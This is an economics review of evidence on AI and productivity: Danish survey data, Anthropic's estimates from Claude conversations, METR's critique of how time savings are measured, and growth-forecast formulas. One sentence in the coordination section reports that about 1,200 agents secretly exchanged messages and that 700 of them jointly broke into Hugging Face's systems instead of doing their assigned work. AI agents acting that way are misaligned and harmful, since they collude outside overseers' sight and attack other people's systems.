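*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) covers 11 occupations in which chatbots can help with some of the work, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Statistics Denmark chose workplaces at random and invited 115,000 workers to take part through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the second survey, in late 2024. Because Statistics Denmark had picked them from official registers, it could link their answers, with identities removed, to monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation.

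People reported their time savings in ranges, which Humlum and Vestergaard converted into a share of working hours. For example, they counted a saving of 15 to 60 minutes per day of use as 37.5 minutes. For someone working eight-hour days, that is 7.8% of working hours with daily chatbot use and 1.6% with weekly use. The average user saved 3.0%, while teachers saved 0.7% and marketing professionals saved 6.1%.

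The Danish figures are workers' own estimates, and the developers in METR's first trial were wrong about whether AI saved them time. But the Microsoft logs show a similar saving of 1.3 hours, or 3.2% of a 40-hour week.

Humlum and Vestergaard estimated the effect on pay by comparing how the earnings of users and non-users changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Users earned 4% to 9% more than similar non-users in the same occupations, but this gap existed before the release and had not changed measurably by December 2024. The confidence intervals rule out an average effect above 2% on earnings or recorded hours. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not changed either, again within 2%.

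For the average user, this is weak evidence that employers kept the gain. If employers had passed on half of a 3% time saving as higher pay, earnings would have risen by 1.5%, which is within the confidence intervals. More surprisingly, people who reported saving more than an hour on each day of use also had no detectable rise in earnings. Consistent with the records, 97.7% of users said AI had not affected their pay.

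The Danish study compared people in the same occupation by whether they used AI, so it would miss a change that affected users and non-users equally. Humlum and Vestergaard think such a change is unlikely, partly because the 11 occupations' share of Denmark's hours and earnings stayed at about 20%. In the United States, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, compared occupations by how much of their work AI could affect. They found that earnings rose after ChatGPT's release in the highly exposed occupations. With this method, researchers can detect a gain that a whole occupation shares, but they can also mistake some other trend in those occupations for an effect of AI.

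Chatbot users were, however, more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, and the earnings of users who did so grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Too few users switched to raise the average, and it is hard to tell whether chatbots helped people into new jobs or people in new jobs found chatbots more useful.

Humlum and Vestergaard had no financial data on firms after 2022, so they could not test whether output rose. Pay and hours can both stay flat while a firm produces more and keeps the proceeds.

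### What employers changed

Where the employer did nothing about chatbots, 41% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Where the employer encouraged use, the figures were 76% and 18%, and where it also provided its own chatbot and training, they were 93% and 28%. Encouragement raised use much more than it raised the benefit to each user. About 15% of users saved over an hour per day of use without any initiative, compared with 18% with encouragement. Encouragement probably also draws in people with less to gain, which would lower the average benefit.

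AI use was higher among workers who received training without encouragement, but slightly fewer of the users saved any time. Humlum and Vestergaard suspect that some of this training was meant to prevent misuse. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, argue that initiatives may also fail because the managers who set AI policy are too far removed from the people who do the work. Their argument is theoretical and adds no new data.

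Chatbots also created work. Among users whose employers had taken no initiative on AI, 8% had taken on new tasks because of it, compared with about 17% where employers had. About 42% of the new tasks involved producing content, 35% involved checking AI output or making sure its use followed the rules, and about a quarter involved fitting AI into existing work. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also had extra work because of them, mostly from dealing with pupils' use of AI.

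### What happens to a saved hour

Of the Danish users who saved time, 85% said they spent it on other tasks, 29% on more of the same task, 7% on breaks and 6% on leisure. People could choose several answers, so these are not shares of the time saved. Whether the hour shows up in productivity statistics depends on how the worker uses it:

| Use of the saved hour | Effect on measured output per hour |
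|---|---|
| More of what customers buy | Rises |
| Better quality | Rises only if statisticians count the improvement as extra output |
| Other tasks | Rises only if they help to produce something that outsiders buy |
| Slack or breaks at work | None, because the hour still counts as worked |
| Less email in the evening | Rises only if the evening hours were on record |
| Checking other people's AI output | None, unless the check prevents a loss of output |

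Suppose 100 office workers, who together work 4,000 hours a week, save 3% of that time, or 120 hours. If a quarter of the saved time goes to work that customers pay for, and those hours are as productive as the rest, output rises by 0.75%. If colleagues then have to spend 10 hours checking AI output instead of doing customers' work, the gain falls to 0.5%. The other 90 hours may still benefit the workers or improve the firm's internal work.

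Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found such a shift of work to colleagues in records from software teams at 718 firms, which adopted AI at different times. Coding productivity rose more than the teams' software output. After the teams adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

### Competence and coordination

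If colleagues are what limits the gain, firms may have to reorganise their work before AI raises their output much. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, give this idea a mathematical form. They separate competence, meaning skill at tasks such as coding and writing, from coordination, the ability to work with others without losing information or pulling in different directions. In their main example, a firm with m workers, average coordination c and competence L has

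output per worker = L · e^(1.75m/(1+m)) · (1+m)^(c−1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly in small firms and then levels off. The last term is the loss from working together, which grows with firm size as long as c is below 1. Output per worker is highest at a firm size of 1.75/(1−c) − 1. When coordination (c) is 0.75, the paper's value for ordinary specialists, the best size is 6. It is about 17 when c is 0.9 and about 57 when c is 0.97. When c is 1 or more, adding workers always raises output per worker, so there is no best size.

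The best firm size does not depend on competence (L), so if AI doubled L, each worker would produce twice as much in a firm of the same shape. Raising coordination from 0.75 to 0.9 at the same competence would increase output per worker by about 42%, but the firm would have to grow from 6 people to 17 to get the full gain.

The model has two thresholds. Supercompetent AI is better than every human at each task, and supercooperative AI has coordination above 1, which lets one giant AI firm take over a large enough market. Imas and colleagues argue that today's AI is approaching the first threshold but still coordinates poorly, which would explain why large gains in ability have changed firms and employment so little. They stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts.

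Their evidence on coordination is mixed. They cite 2025 studies in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, though agents have improved since. In September 2026, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown still attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to agents working together. But in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them jointly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, instead of doing their assigned work.

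The model is less helpful on the gap between task gains and output. In it, output rises in proportion to competence even if coordination never improves, so poor coordination alone cannot explain why a large gain in competence would bring only a small gain in output. The paper's other assumption, that L depends most on a firm's weakest skill, explains the gap better and resembles the bottleneck arguments about software. The model also concerns AI agents that firms employ like workers, not an assistant that helps someone with email. Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or the structure of markets, but the Danish records to the end of 2024 show no effect on wages.

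Better agents may not remove the need to reorganise. According to *Harder Than the Task* (2026), a group of capable agents would face the same problems as a human organisation, such as working out who knows what, who may overrule whom and who can sign off a decision. Faster work could make these problems more visible. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model how firms divide work into jobs when AI can carry out several consecutive steps as one chain, and find that productivity does not rise linearly as AI improves. A small improvement may achieve little until it lets a firm divide work into jobs differently.

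### Whether reorganised work brings larger gains

The clearest evidence that it can comes from medicine. In a Swedish trial that Imas summarises, clinics randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two readers examine each scan, or to screening with AI support. With AI support, the number of readings fell by 44%, from about two per woman to little more than one, and the clinics found 29% more cancers. The time saving came from changing the rule that every scan needs two readers, which no radiologist could have done alone.

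Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, studied small sellers on a Chinese shopping platform that added AI to its business software for sellers in 2024. Monthly sales rose by 51.6% among sellers that used the AI, mainly because they received more orders, and they spent less staff time on each order. The gains were proportionally largest for the smallest sellers. That fits the coordination argument, since a shop with one or two people can change its whole routine with little coordination. But higher sales are not the same as higher productivity, and the sellers chose whether to use the AI. Barwick and colleagues allow for that choice by matching users with similar non-users, and a second statistical method confirmed the result.

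Among firms more generally, *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) attributes the productivity gains from investing in AI to organisation capital, the lasting knowledge a firm gains through experience about how to produce efficiently. The paper measures organisation capital from workers' job descriptions and finds that the gains come from jobs in which people with AI skills build this knowledge.

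Even Danish workplaces that combined encouragement, training and their own chatbot had no measurable change in pay or employment. This is weak evidence against gains from reorganising work, because encouraging chatbot use is a much smaller change than dropping the second reader of a scan, and the Danish data contain no measure of output that could show a gain. Firms that reorganise may also be better run to begin with. A Danish firm that was already twice as productive as another was about 5 percentage points more likely to encourage chatbot use, so a simple comparison of firms would credit AI with some of an advantage they already had.

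## Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations and METR's objection

The Danish workers who used chatbots estimated that they saved 3% of their working hours on average. Anthropic instead had its model Claude read records of its conversations and estimate the time saved. These estimates implied that US labour productivity would rise by roughly 17% if everyone adopted the AI of late 2025. Economists at METR replied that people use AI for different work from what they did before they had it, so the hours saved on today's work can far exceed the gain in useful output.

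### How Claude estimated the time saved

Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, sampled 100,000 chats from Claude.ai. Claude read each transcript and estimated how many hours a competent professional with the right skills would need to do the work unaided, and how many minutes the user had spent, including reading, thinking and revising. By these estimates, the work would have taken 1.4 hours on average without AI, and Claude cut that by 80%, to about 17 minutes. The savings varied widely. Curriculum work that would have taken 4.5 hours unaided took users 11 minutes, but checking diagnostic images took only 20% less time, probably because experts are already quick at it.

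Tamkin and McCrory tested these estimates in two ways. When they reworded the question, Claude's answers correlated at 0.89 to 0.93, so they were consistent, though not necessarily accurate. They also gave Claude the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software jobs whose real duration developers had logged. Claude's estimates correlated with the real times at 0.46, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own forecasts, and Claude tended to overestimate short jobs and underestimate long ones. The second test checked only the time without AI, and only for software jobs, and nobody timed the users of Claude.ai.

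Claude matched each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation, and estimated how much of the working week each task takes. For example, it estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. Tamkin and McCrory then weighted each occupation by its share of all US wages, assumed no gain on any task missing from their sample, and used Hulten's theorem to combine the gains into an estimate for the whole economy.

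METR simplifies the calculation to 0.11 × ln 5, a gain of about 17%. People regularly use Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and an 80% time saving makes those tasks five times as fast. The product is more exactly 0.177, which is a logarithm and corresponds to a 19% rise in productivity. Spread over ten years, that is 1.8% a year, the figure that Tamkin and McCrory report. US labour productivity has grown by 1.8% a year since 2019, so its growth would double.

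### Anthropic's caveats and its revision

Tamkin and McCrory present the 1.8% as an exercise rather than a forecast. It assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years and that AI never improves, which they think unlikely. It also leaves out gains from reorganising firms or speeding up research.

Other omissions make the figure too high. People bring Claude the work they expect it to do well, and a transcript does not show what they do with the answer. If the user in the average conversation spent another 15 minutes checking the result, the task would take 32 minutes instead of 17. The speedup would fall from five times to 2.6 times, and METR's one-line calculation would give 11%. Tamkin and McCrory point out that randomised trials found smaller time savings than they did, and that one trial found none.

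In January 2026 Anthropic repeated the calculation with a million Claude.ai conversations and a million records from its API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. This time it allowed for Claude failing some tasks and for tasks within an occupation being hard to substitute for one another. The table shows the estimated percentage points added to annual US labour productivity growth over a decade.

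| Assumption | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| As in the first estimate (σ = 1) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Allowing for failures | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Tasks hard to substitute (σ = 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Tasks hard to substitute, and allowing for failures | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Tasks easy to substitute (σ = 1.5) | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Anthropic adjusted for failures by multiplying each task's gain by Claude's success rate, about two-thirds on Claude.ai. This is a mild adjustment because it treats failed attempts as if they took no time. If a third of attempts fail and the user then does the work by hand, the average task takes 17 + 28 = 45 minutes, compared with 84 without Claude, and METR's version of the calculation gives about 7% instead of 12%. Anthropic's approach is right if workers know in advance which parts of a task Claude can do and use it only for those.

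The estimate also depends on which tasks count as ones that Claude does. Anthropic included only tasks with at least 200 of the million conversations, a threshold it chose because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year. Including every task with at least 15 conversations would have raised the estimate to about 5 points a year. That figure is hard to believe, because most workers in an occupation may well never give Claude a task that is rare in the sample, but the larger sample doesn't independently support the 1.8 either.

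By September 2026, Anthropic's economists were using a speed-up much smaller than fivefold. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* estimates that each piece of work done with AI in mid-2026 goes 1.35 to 1.57 times as fast, based partly on trials and the GitHub study. In natural logarithms, that is a gain of 0.30 to 0.45, compared with 1.61 for a fivefold speed-up. Applying it to METR's 11% of tasks gives a gain of 3% to 5%.

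### Uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value

Correcting for failures and checking would still leave the problem that METR raised in May 2026, which concerns the choice of work to measure. METR calls the work a person did in a typical day before AI the old tasks. The new tasks are what the same person chooses to do in a day once AI is available, including work that AI does not help with. It then distinguishes three measures:

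- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks took without AI, divided by the time they would take with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the time the new tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Uplift in value is the value of a day's work with AI, divided by the value of a day's work before it.

In METR's example, a software engineer works eight hours a day, and a document and a pull request each take an hour. Before AI, the engineer produces four of each per day. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't change the time a document takes. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so produces four documents and eight pull requests.

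The old day's work, which took eight hours, would take six with AI, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%. The new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or +50%. METR assumes that a day's work is worth the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. This value rises from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.66, or +41%.

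Value lies between the other two because the engineer chose each day's mix of work over others that were possible. With AI, the engineer could have produced a third more of everything in eight hours, about 5.3 documents and 5.3 pull requests, but preferred four documents and eight pull requests. That mix must be worth at least as much, so value rose by at least a third. Before AI, the engineer could have produced two-thirds of the new mix in eight hours but preferred four of each. Two-thirds of the new mix is therefore worth no more than the old day's work, so value rose by at most half. The economist A. A. Konüs used the same reasoning in 1924 to set limits on changes in the cost of living when shoppers switch to whatever has become cheaper.

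The limits are close together here because AI changed task times only a little. In METR's more extreme example, a pull request that took five hours now takes one. The engineer goes from four documents and four-fifths of a pull request a day to four of each. Uplift is then 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks.

METR's square-root rule is the case σ = 1, in which the engineer does not change how much time goes to each kind of work. The formula for the programmer's week gives the results for other values:

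| Speed-up on pull requests | σ | Old tasks | Value | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 1 | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| Five times as fast | 0 | +67% | +67% | +67% |
| Five times as fast | 0.5 | +67% | +91% | +124% |
| Five times as fast | 1 | +67% | +124% | +200% |
| Five times as fast | 2 | +67% | +200% | +333% |

At σ = 0 the engineer keeps the old mix of work and all three measures agree. The more readily pull requests can replace documents, the more the measures differ. Asking the engineer how long today's work would have taken by hand gives the last column, which is too high for every σ above 0.

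### When the ranking fails

The argument holds only if the engineer knows how much AI speeds up each kind of work. Suppose AI doubles the speed of pull requests as before, but the engineer wrongly believes it has sped up documents instead. The engineer spends six hours on documents and two on pull requests, and produces six documents and four pull requests. Those would have taken ten hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 25%, below the 33% on old tasks. Value rises by only 22%, less than either.

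Mistakes like this are plausible because the developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged the effect of AI. METR accepts that such mistakes, or time spent learning a tool, can reverse the ranking. It adds that dividing a day into tasks is partly arbitrary, which makes all three measures less exact than the formulas make them look.

A second condition is that doubling the amount of each kind of work doubles its value. Suppose the engineer makes no mistakes but the team needs only four pull requests a day. The engineer then spends the two saved hours on documents, and the result is again six documents and four pull requests. Uplift on new tasks is lower than uplift on old tasks even though the engineer has used the time well.

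According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, the philosopher Toby Ord criticised METR's assumptions about value, and METR's economists replied that these were simplifications but their main point did not depend on them. Cunningham and Whitfill show one case that supports this reply. If an hour spent on one activity, such as leisure, is always worth the same, the ranking holds for the number of hours saved instead of for ratios. In the example of the team that needs only four pull requests, AI saves two hours on either the old or the new day's work, and the gain is worth two hours.

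### Shifts within a category of work

On the face of it, the ranking suggests that Anthropic's figure is too low. Tamkin and McCrory took their weights from O*NET, which describes work roughly as people did it before AI. If the fivefold speed-up held across the affected 11% of that work, output on old tasks would rise by a factor of 1/(0.89 + 0.11/5) ≈ 1.10, an uplift of about 10%. The gain in value would be at least that large, and larger if people moved their time towards the faster work.

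METR still thinks 17% is probably too high, because the speed-up comes from new tasks while the weights come from old ones. For example, Tamkin and McCrory found that Claude saves 87% of the time needed for the O*NET task of preparing invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements and other documents, but they add that this figure applies to the documents people ask Claude to handle.

Suppose a secretary used to spend four hours a week on such documents, all of it on invoices and routine letters that a chatbot does not speed up. Now the secretary spends three hours on those and one hour using Claude to turn source material into memos. The memos would have taken five hours by hand, and nobody used to write them. The speed-up measured from the Claude conversations is fivefold, and the category still takes four hours a week, as σ = 1 would predict. Anthropic's method would therefore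 treat all four hours as five times as productive.

Yet the invoices and letters take as long as before, so the uplift on old tasks is zero. The memos are presumably worth at least the hour of routine work the secretary gave up for them, but less than the five hours that nobody had been willing to spend. METR concludes that the speed-up in the conversations can be huge while the gain in value is tiny, if people shift enough between tasks within each category.

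Windfall Trust, which publishes a newsletter on the economics of AI, disputes METR's objection. It argues that O*NET's tasks are already narrow, and that a chatbot can do METR's chosen examples, translating and writing, from start to finish. This is a fair point about a translator, whose O*NET task is rewriting written material in another language, but it is weaker for the secretary, since an invoice and a memo are quite different work. Even a translator might give Claude a casual email that nobody would have paid to have translated, while still translating a contract by hand. O*NET's categories do not distinguish between the email and the contract, so they cannot be used to measure how often this happens.

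Selection would raise the estimate even if nobody changed which tasks they did. If a translator uses Claude for the easy tenth of the texts and does the rest by hand, the conversations contain only that tenth. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge this bias.

### Cadillac tasks

Uplift on new tasks can be most misleading when AI makes work practical that people would never have done before. METR calls such work a Cadillac task, after Cunningham's example of a Cadillac falling to the price of an ordinary Toyota while other car prices stay the same. Many people then drive a Cadillac, but they are not richer by the amount its price fell, because they would never have paid the old price.

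One of METR's two economists began using Claude Code to build apps for personal use when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Earlier tools had sped up the work, but not enough to make it worthwhile. Cunningham and Whitfill infer that the apps had little value, because the economist had built almost none when building one took months.

Their general method is to ask how many apps a person would build depending on the time each one takes. Suppose an app takes 40 hours by hand and one hour with AI, and the person builds ten with AI. The saving on new tasks is 10 × 39 = 390 hours. If the person would have started building apps only when each took two hours, each app is worth about two hours of the person's time. The real gain is then 10 × 1 = 10 hours, so the saving on new tasks is 39 times too high. The saving on old tasks is zero because the person built no apps before,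 which is slightly too low.

Cunningham makes the same point with an imaginary machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. A household that bought no gold before gains nothing when the gain is measured by its old spending. If it now spends 1% of its income on golden door handles and pans, those would have cost its entire income at the old price. Measured by its new spending, its income has therefore doubled, even though it has only gained slightly nicer door handles and pans.

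Hulten's theorem doesn't solve this problem, because a task that took no time before AI gets no weight in it, however valuable the task might become.

Cunningham and Whitfill think Cadillac tasks are common and may partly explain why workers report being two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest. Windfall Trust finds this more convincing than measurement error or slow adoption. The explanation fits the GitHub study, where the number of new apps rose steeply but their total use did not. But it accounts for only part of the gap. In the toy web server and office writing trials, everyone did the same assigned task, so the gains cannot come from a shift towards Cadillac tasks. Such tasks mainly affect self-reported productivity and estimates based on AI usage records.

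### How much work would not have been done without AI

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) applied a version of Anthropic's method to 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff in January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts of each session, and the analysis compared that estimate with the time when the person was typing messages. The staff appeared to do this work 1.5 to 13 times as fast.

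METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain. GPT-5's estimates were mostly higher than those METR staff made for a sample of 34. Several staff also estimated their own speed-up over a few days' work, and all gave lower figures than the analysis did. For one person, METR found that 3.5 of eight pull requests would not have existed without AI, and these made up about 47% of the time all eight would have taken by hand. METR also cites an internal Anthropic survey in which staff said 27% of their work with Claude would not otherwise have been done.

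The person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. METR's earlier trials had developers work on one issue at a time, so they may have missed a gain from working on several at once. But the extra tasks may be less valuable, and the records are not enough to determine which effect is larger.

Even a correct speedup for work done with AI has to be averaged with the rest of the day. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding four times as fast and four hours in meetings that AI does not change. That day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 2.5. If the researcher also spent four hours coding before AI, the old day's tasks now take five hours instead of eight, so uplift on old tasks is 1.6. At σ = 1, the value of the day's work has doubled.

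Surveys suggest that many people are changing the kind of work they do. Of the roughly 9,700 Claude users whose answers Anthropic (2026) linked to their usage, 86% reported gains in speed and 82% in the scope of their work. These users are not typical of workers generally, and a wider scope may include valuable work as well as Cadillac tasks. Some developers in METR's second trial also said they now chose tasks that suited AI agents. For this reason, a later METR (2026) survey asked people about the value of their work separately from its speed.

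Cunningham proposes more direct tests. Researchers could ask people to list their tasks and mark which ones they would do with and without AI. They could also make AI slower or more tedious to use, for instance by requiring a one-minute puzzle before each task, and see which tasks people drop. If most of the apparent saving comes from work that people abandon over a one-minute delay, that work was worth little more than the time it took with AI.

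## Two growth forecasts from the same formula

Anthropic and METR disagreed about how much time AI saves on a task. A growth forecast also needs the share of the economy's work that AI will do, and economists disagree about that share even more. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise TFP by about 0.7% over ten years. A few months later, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own numbers into his formula and got almost 7%.

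The formula multiplies four inputs:

TFP gain over ten years = share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks worth automating × saving in labour cost × labour's share of the cost

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, derives the formula from Hulten's theorem, assuming that AI works by making existing tasks cheaper. A task counts as exposed if raters judge that a language model, alone or with software built on it, could at least halve the time the task takes. An exposed task is worth automating if AI costs less than the labour it saves. The formula includes the last input because tasks also use equipment and buildings, which AI does not make cheaper.

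MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs to both forecasts side by side. In Acemoglu's forecast, 20% of the economy's tasks by value are exposed to AI and 23% of those are worth automating, so AI affects 4.6% of tasks by value. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of those tasks, and labour makes up 53.5% of their total cost, so they become 14.4% cheaper. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66%.

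### Changing one input at a time

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, changed all four inputs. Each row below changes one more of them:

| | Exposed | Worth automating | Labour cost saving | Labour share | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% |
| New exposure | 60% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 1.99% |
| New share worth automating | 60% | 50% | 27% | 53.5% | 4.33% |
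| New cost saving | 60% | 50% | 40% | 53.5% | 6.42% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.84% |

Spread over ten years, the total in the last row equals the 0.68 percentage points a year that Aghion and Bunel report. The four changes multiply the total by about 3.0, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07. On a proportional scale, the first two account for four-fifths of the disagreement and the cost saving for about a sixth. Task-level trials provide evidence only on the cost saving, so even perfect trials would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

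The difference in labour share is accidental. Aghion and Bunel say they kept Acemoglu's value, 0.57. The abstract of Acemoglu's April 2024 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gives a total of 0.71%, which equals 4.6% × 27% × 57%, so he evidently lowered the share after that draft.

The 60% exposure figure comes from a study that rated the abilities jobs require, while studies that rated individual tasks found about 20%. The 60% is also a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel treat as a share of GDP by assuming that exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few sectors. About 62% of US workers have management, professional, sales or office jobs, so using 60% comes close to counting all such work as exposed.

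Aghion and Bunel call 0.68 points a year their median estimate, within a range of 0.07 to 1.24. However, that estimate assumes a cost saving of 40%, the top of the range they consider plausible, and an exposure near the top of its range. Using the middle of each range gives 0.43 points a year.

Aghion and Bunel also made a forecast from history. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose by 1.3 points a year when factories adopted electricity in the 1920s, and US growth rose by 0.8 points a year with computers and the internet after 1995. These figures are for labour productivity, so they are not directly comparable with 0.68 points of TFP. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity because factories had to replace the single shaft that drove all their machines and rearrange the floor. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, so they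 expect gains from AI soon. Counting from the release of ChatGPT would put the gains in the 2050s.

### The studies behind the cost saving

Acemoglu's 27% is the average of two of the early trials, 40% from the writing experiment and 14% from the first version of the customer support study. He left out the first Copilot trial because its task was so narrow. Aghion and Bunel included it and averaged 56%, 40% and 25% to get 40%. The 25% is their reading of how the support agents' gain developed over several months, but the average gain in the published study is 15%. Using 15% would lower their forecast from 0.68 to 0.63 points.

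These averages mix cuts in time with extra output per hour. Producing 14% more per hour is equivalent to a 12% cut in time, so converting it hardly changes Acemoglu's average. The choice of unit matters more for large gains. The *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”*, by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, collects seven studies from 2020 to 2023 whose results average 37% as published and 57% when converted to extra output.

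The right unit for the formula depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. For a task that takes 40% less time, the formula for the programmer's week gives a gain of about 0.40 times the task's share of cost at σ = 0, 0.51 times at σ = 1 and 0.67 times at σ = 2. Entering the cut in time, as both forecasts mostly do, therefore amounts to assuming that people do no more of a task when it takes less time. At σ = 1, Acemoglu's total would be 0.79% and Aghion and Bunel's 8.8%.

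### What AI progress has overtaken

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and three colleagues, Anthropic's research institute, September 2026) starts from estimates of how much people use AI, which can be used to check the 2024 inputs.

The 20% exposure estimate now looks too low. By late 2025, people were using Claude significantly for tasks that made up 14% of US work. That figure counts tasks where Claude only assists at half weight, and it excludes tasks with little use and the use of other companies' chatbots.

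The 23% for tasks worth automating has the weakest basis. It comes from a study that estimated what share of visual tasks US firms could profitably automate with computer vision at the prices of the time. Applying it to the next decade assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel got their 50% from the same study by assuming that computing costs fall 22% a year, and a fall of 50% a year would give 80%. Language models have also made computer vision a less useful comparison, since one general model can do many kinds of work.

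However, firms don't automate every task they profitably could. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI for about 10% of the work in the affected tasks. They start from a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, and lower that figure because those firms use AI for only some of their work. By that estimate, AI was involved in about 1.4% of all US work, compared with the 4.6% that Acemoglu expected after ten years and Aghion and Bunel's 30%.

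The cost savings estimated from the early trials have held up better than the trials' age would suggest. Korinek and colleagues' range for the gain per piece of work in mid-2026 is equivalent to a cost cut of 26% to 36%. The low end is close to Acemoglu's 27%, and the high end is below Aghion and Bunel's 40%. Coding tools have improved greatly since the early trials, but Demirer and colleagues found that a 180% rise in commits translated into a 30% rise in releases. Acemoglu had warned that the early trials covered tasks that are easy to learn and score, and that gains would be smaller where success depends on context.

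With the mid-2026 figures, the formula gives a TFP gain of 0.25% to 0.38% so far, about 40% to 60% of what Acemoglu expected by 2034. This result is proportional to the 10% figure, which is partly a judgement. Still, Acemoglu's forecast now seems likely to be too low unless AI use stops growing. For Aghion and Bunel's forecast to come true, the share of work done with AI would have to rise about twentyfold by 2034.

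### When some sectors gain more than others

Both forecasts use one average for the whole economy. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) instead projects the gain in each of 65 US industries and then combines them. The Japanese blogger himaginary, in *奇跡か伝説か?*, reproduces an earlier abstract in which the largest gains, in finance, information technology and professional services, are up to thirty times those in farming, fishing and mining.

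Such differences can slow growth through the Baumol effect, in which sectors that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending. Suppose people split their spending equally between two sectors, and AI doubles productivity in one while the other stays the same. The fast sector's product now costs half as much relative to the slow sector's. If σ between the two products is 0.5, people buy 41% more of the cheaper product relative to the other. Because its relative price has halved, relative spending on it still falls by 29%. The fast sector's share of spending drops from 50% to 41%, so its next improvement adds less to overall growth. Something similar happened as manufacturing became cheaper and services took over a larger part of the economy.

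The formula for the programmer's week also gives the total gain here, with sectors in place of tasks:

| Productivity in the fast sector | Total gain if spending shares stay at half | Total gain at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% higher | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Twice as high | 41% | 37% |
| Ten times as high | 216% | 131% |

The Baumol effect makes little difference to gains of the size that these economists forecast for the next decade, but it matters if AI transforms some sectors and leaves others almost untouched.

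Filippucci and colleagues show that keeping workers in the fast sector reduces the gain in total output, because the price of that sector's product must fall even further before people will buy all the extra output. In the example with doubled productivity, total output rises by 37% if workers can move to the slow sector and by 33% if they can't. When they can't, the fast sector's share of spending falls to a third.

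The OECD economists' estimates lie between the two 2024 forecasts or a little above them. Their 2024 working paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points of extra TFP growth a year, and the 2026 paper estimates up to 0.9. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) puts the effect on labour productivity at 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in countries with large finance and technology sectors, such as the United States and Britain. In several other G7 countries the projected gain is up to 50% smaller.

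### Software engineering as a channel

Another way to avoid an economy-wide average is to study one kind of work closely. *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI* (Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) does this for software engineering, where researchers have the best records of what AI changes.

*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) puts the production and delivery of software at about 4% of GDP in some economies. If every developer there used all the current tools, and 30% more releases meant 30% more software of the same value, a rough calculation gives a GDP gain of 1.2%, almost twice Acemoglu's total for all work. If half of developers did so, the gain would be 0.6%. Both figures are probably too high, since total releases probably rose by less than 30% and total use of new apps has not grown.

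Bontadini and colleagues call a gain of this kind the production effect. The use effect is the further gain that comes when other industries install more software and each of their workers produces more. Counting both effects, and treating AI as a better way to create software, designs and other knowledge, they estimate that AI could add up to 1 percentage point a year to US labour productivity growth and about 0.3 points in Europe. AI has an advantage over earlier technologies because it improves an activity that is already large, whereas steam engines took about a century to reach 4% of Britain's GDP. These estimates depend on how much of software's growth comes from AI, because software was already contributing a great deal to productivity growth before chatbots existed.

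### New products and faster research

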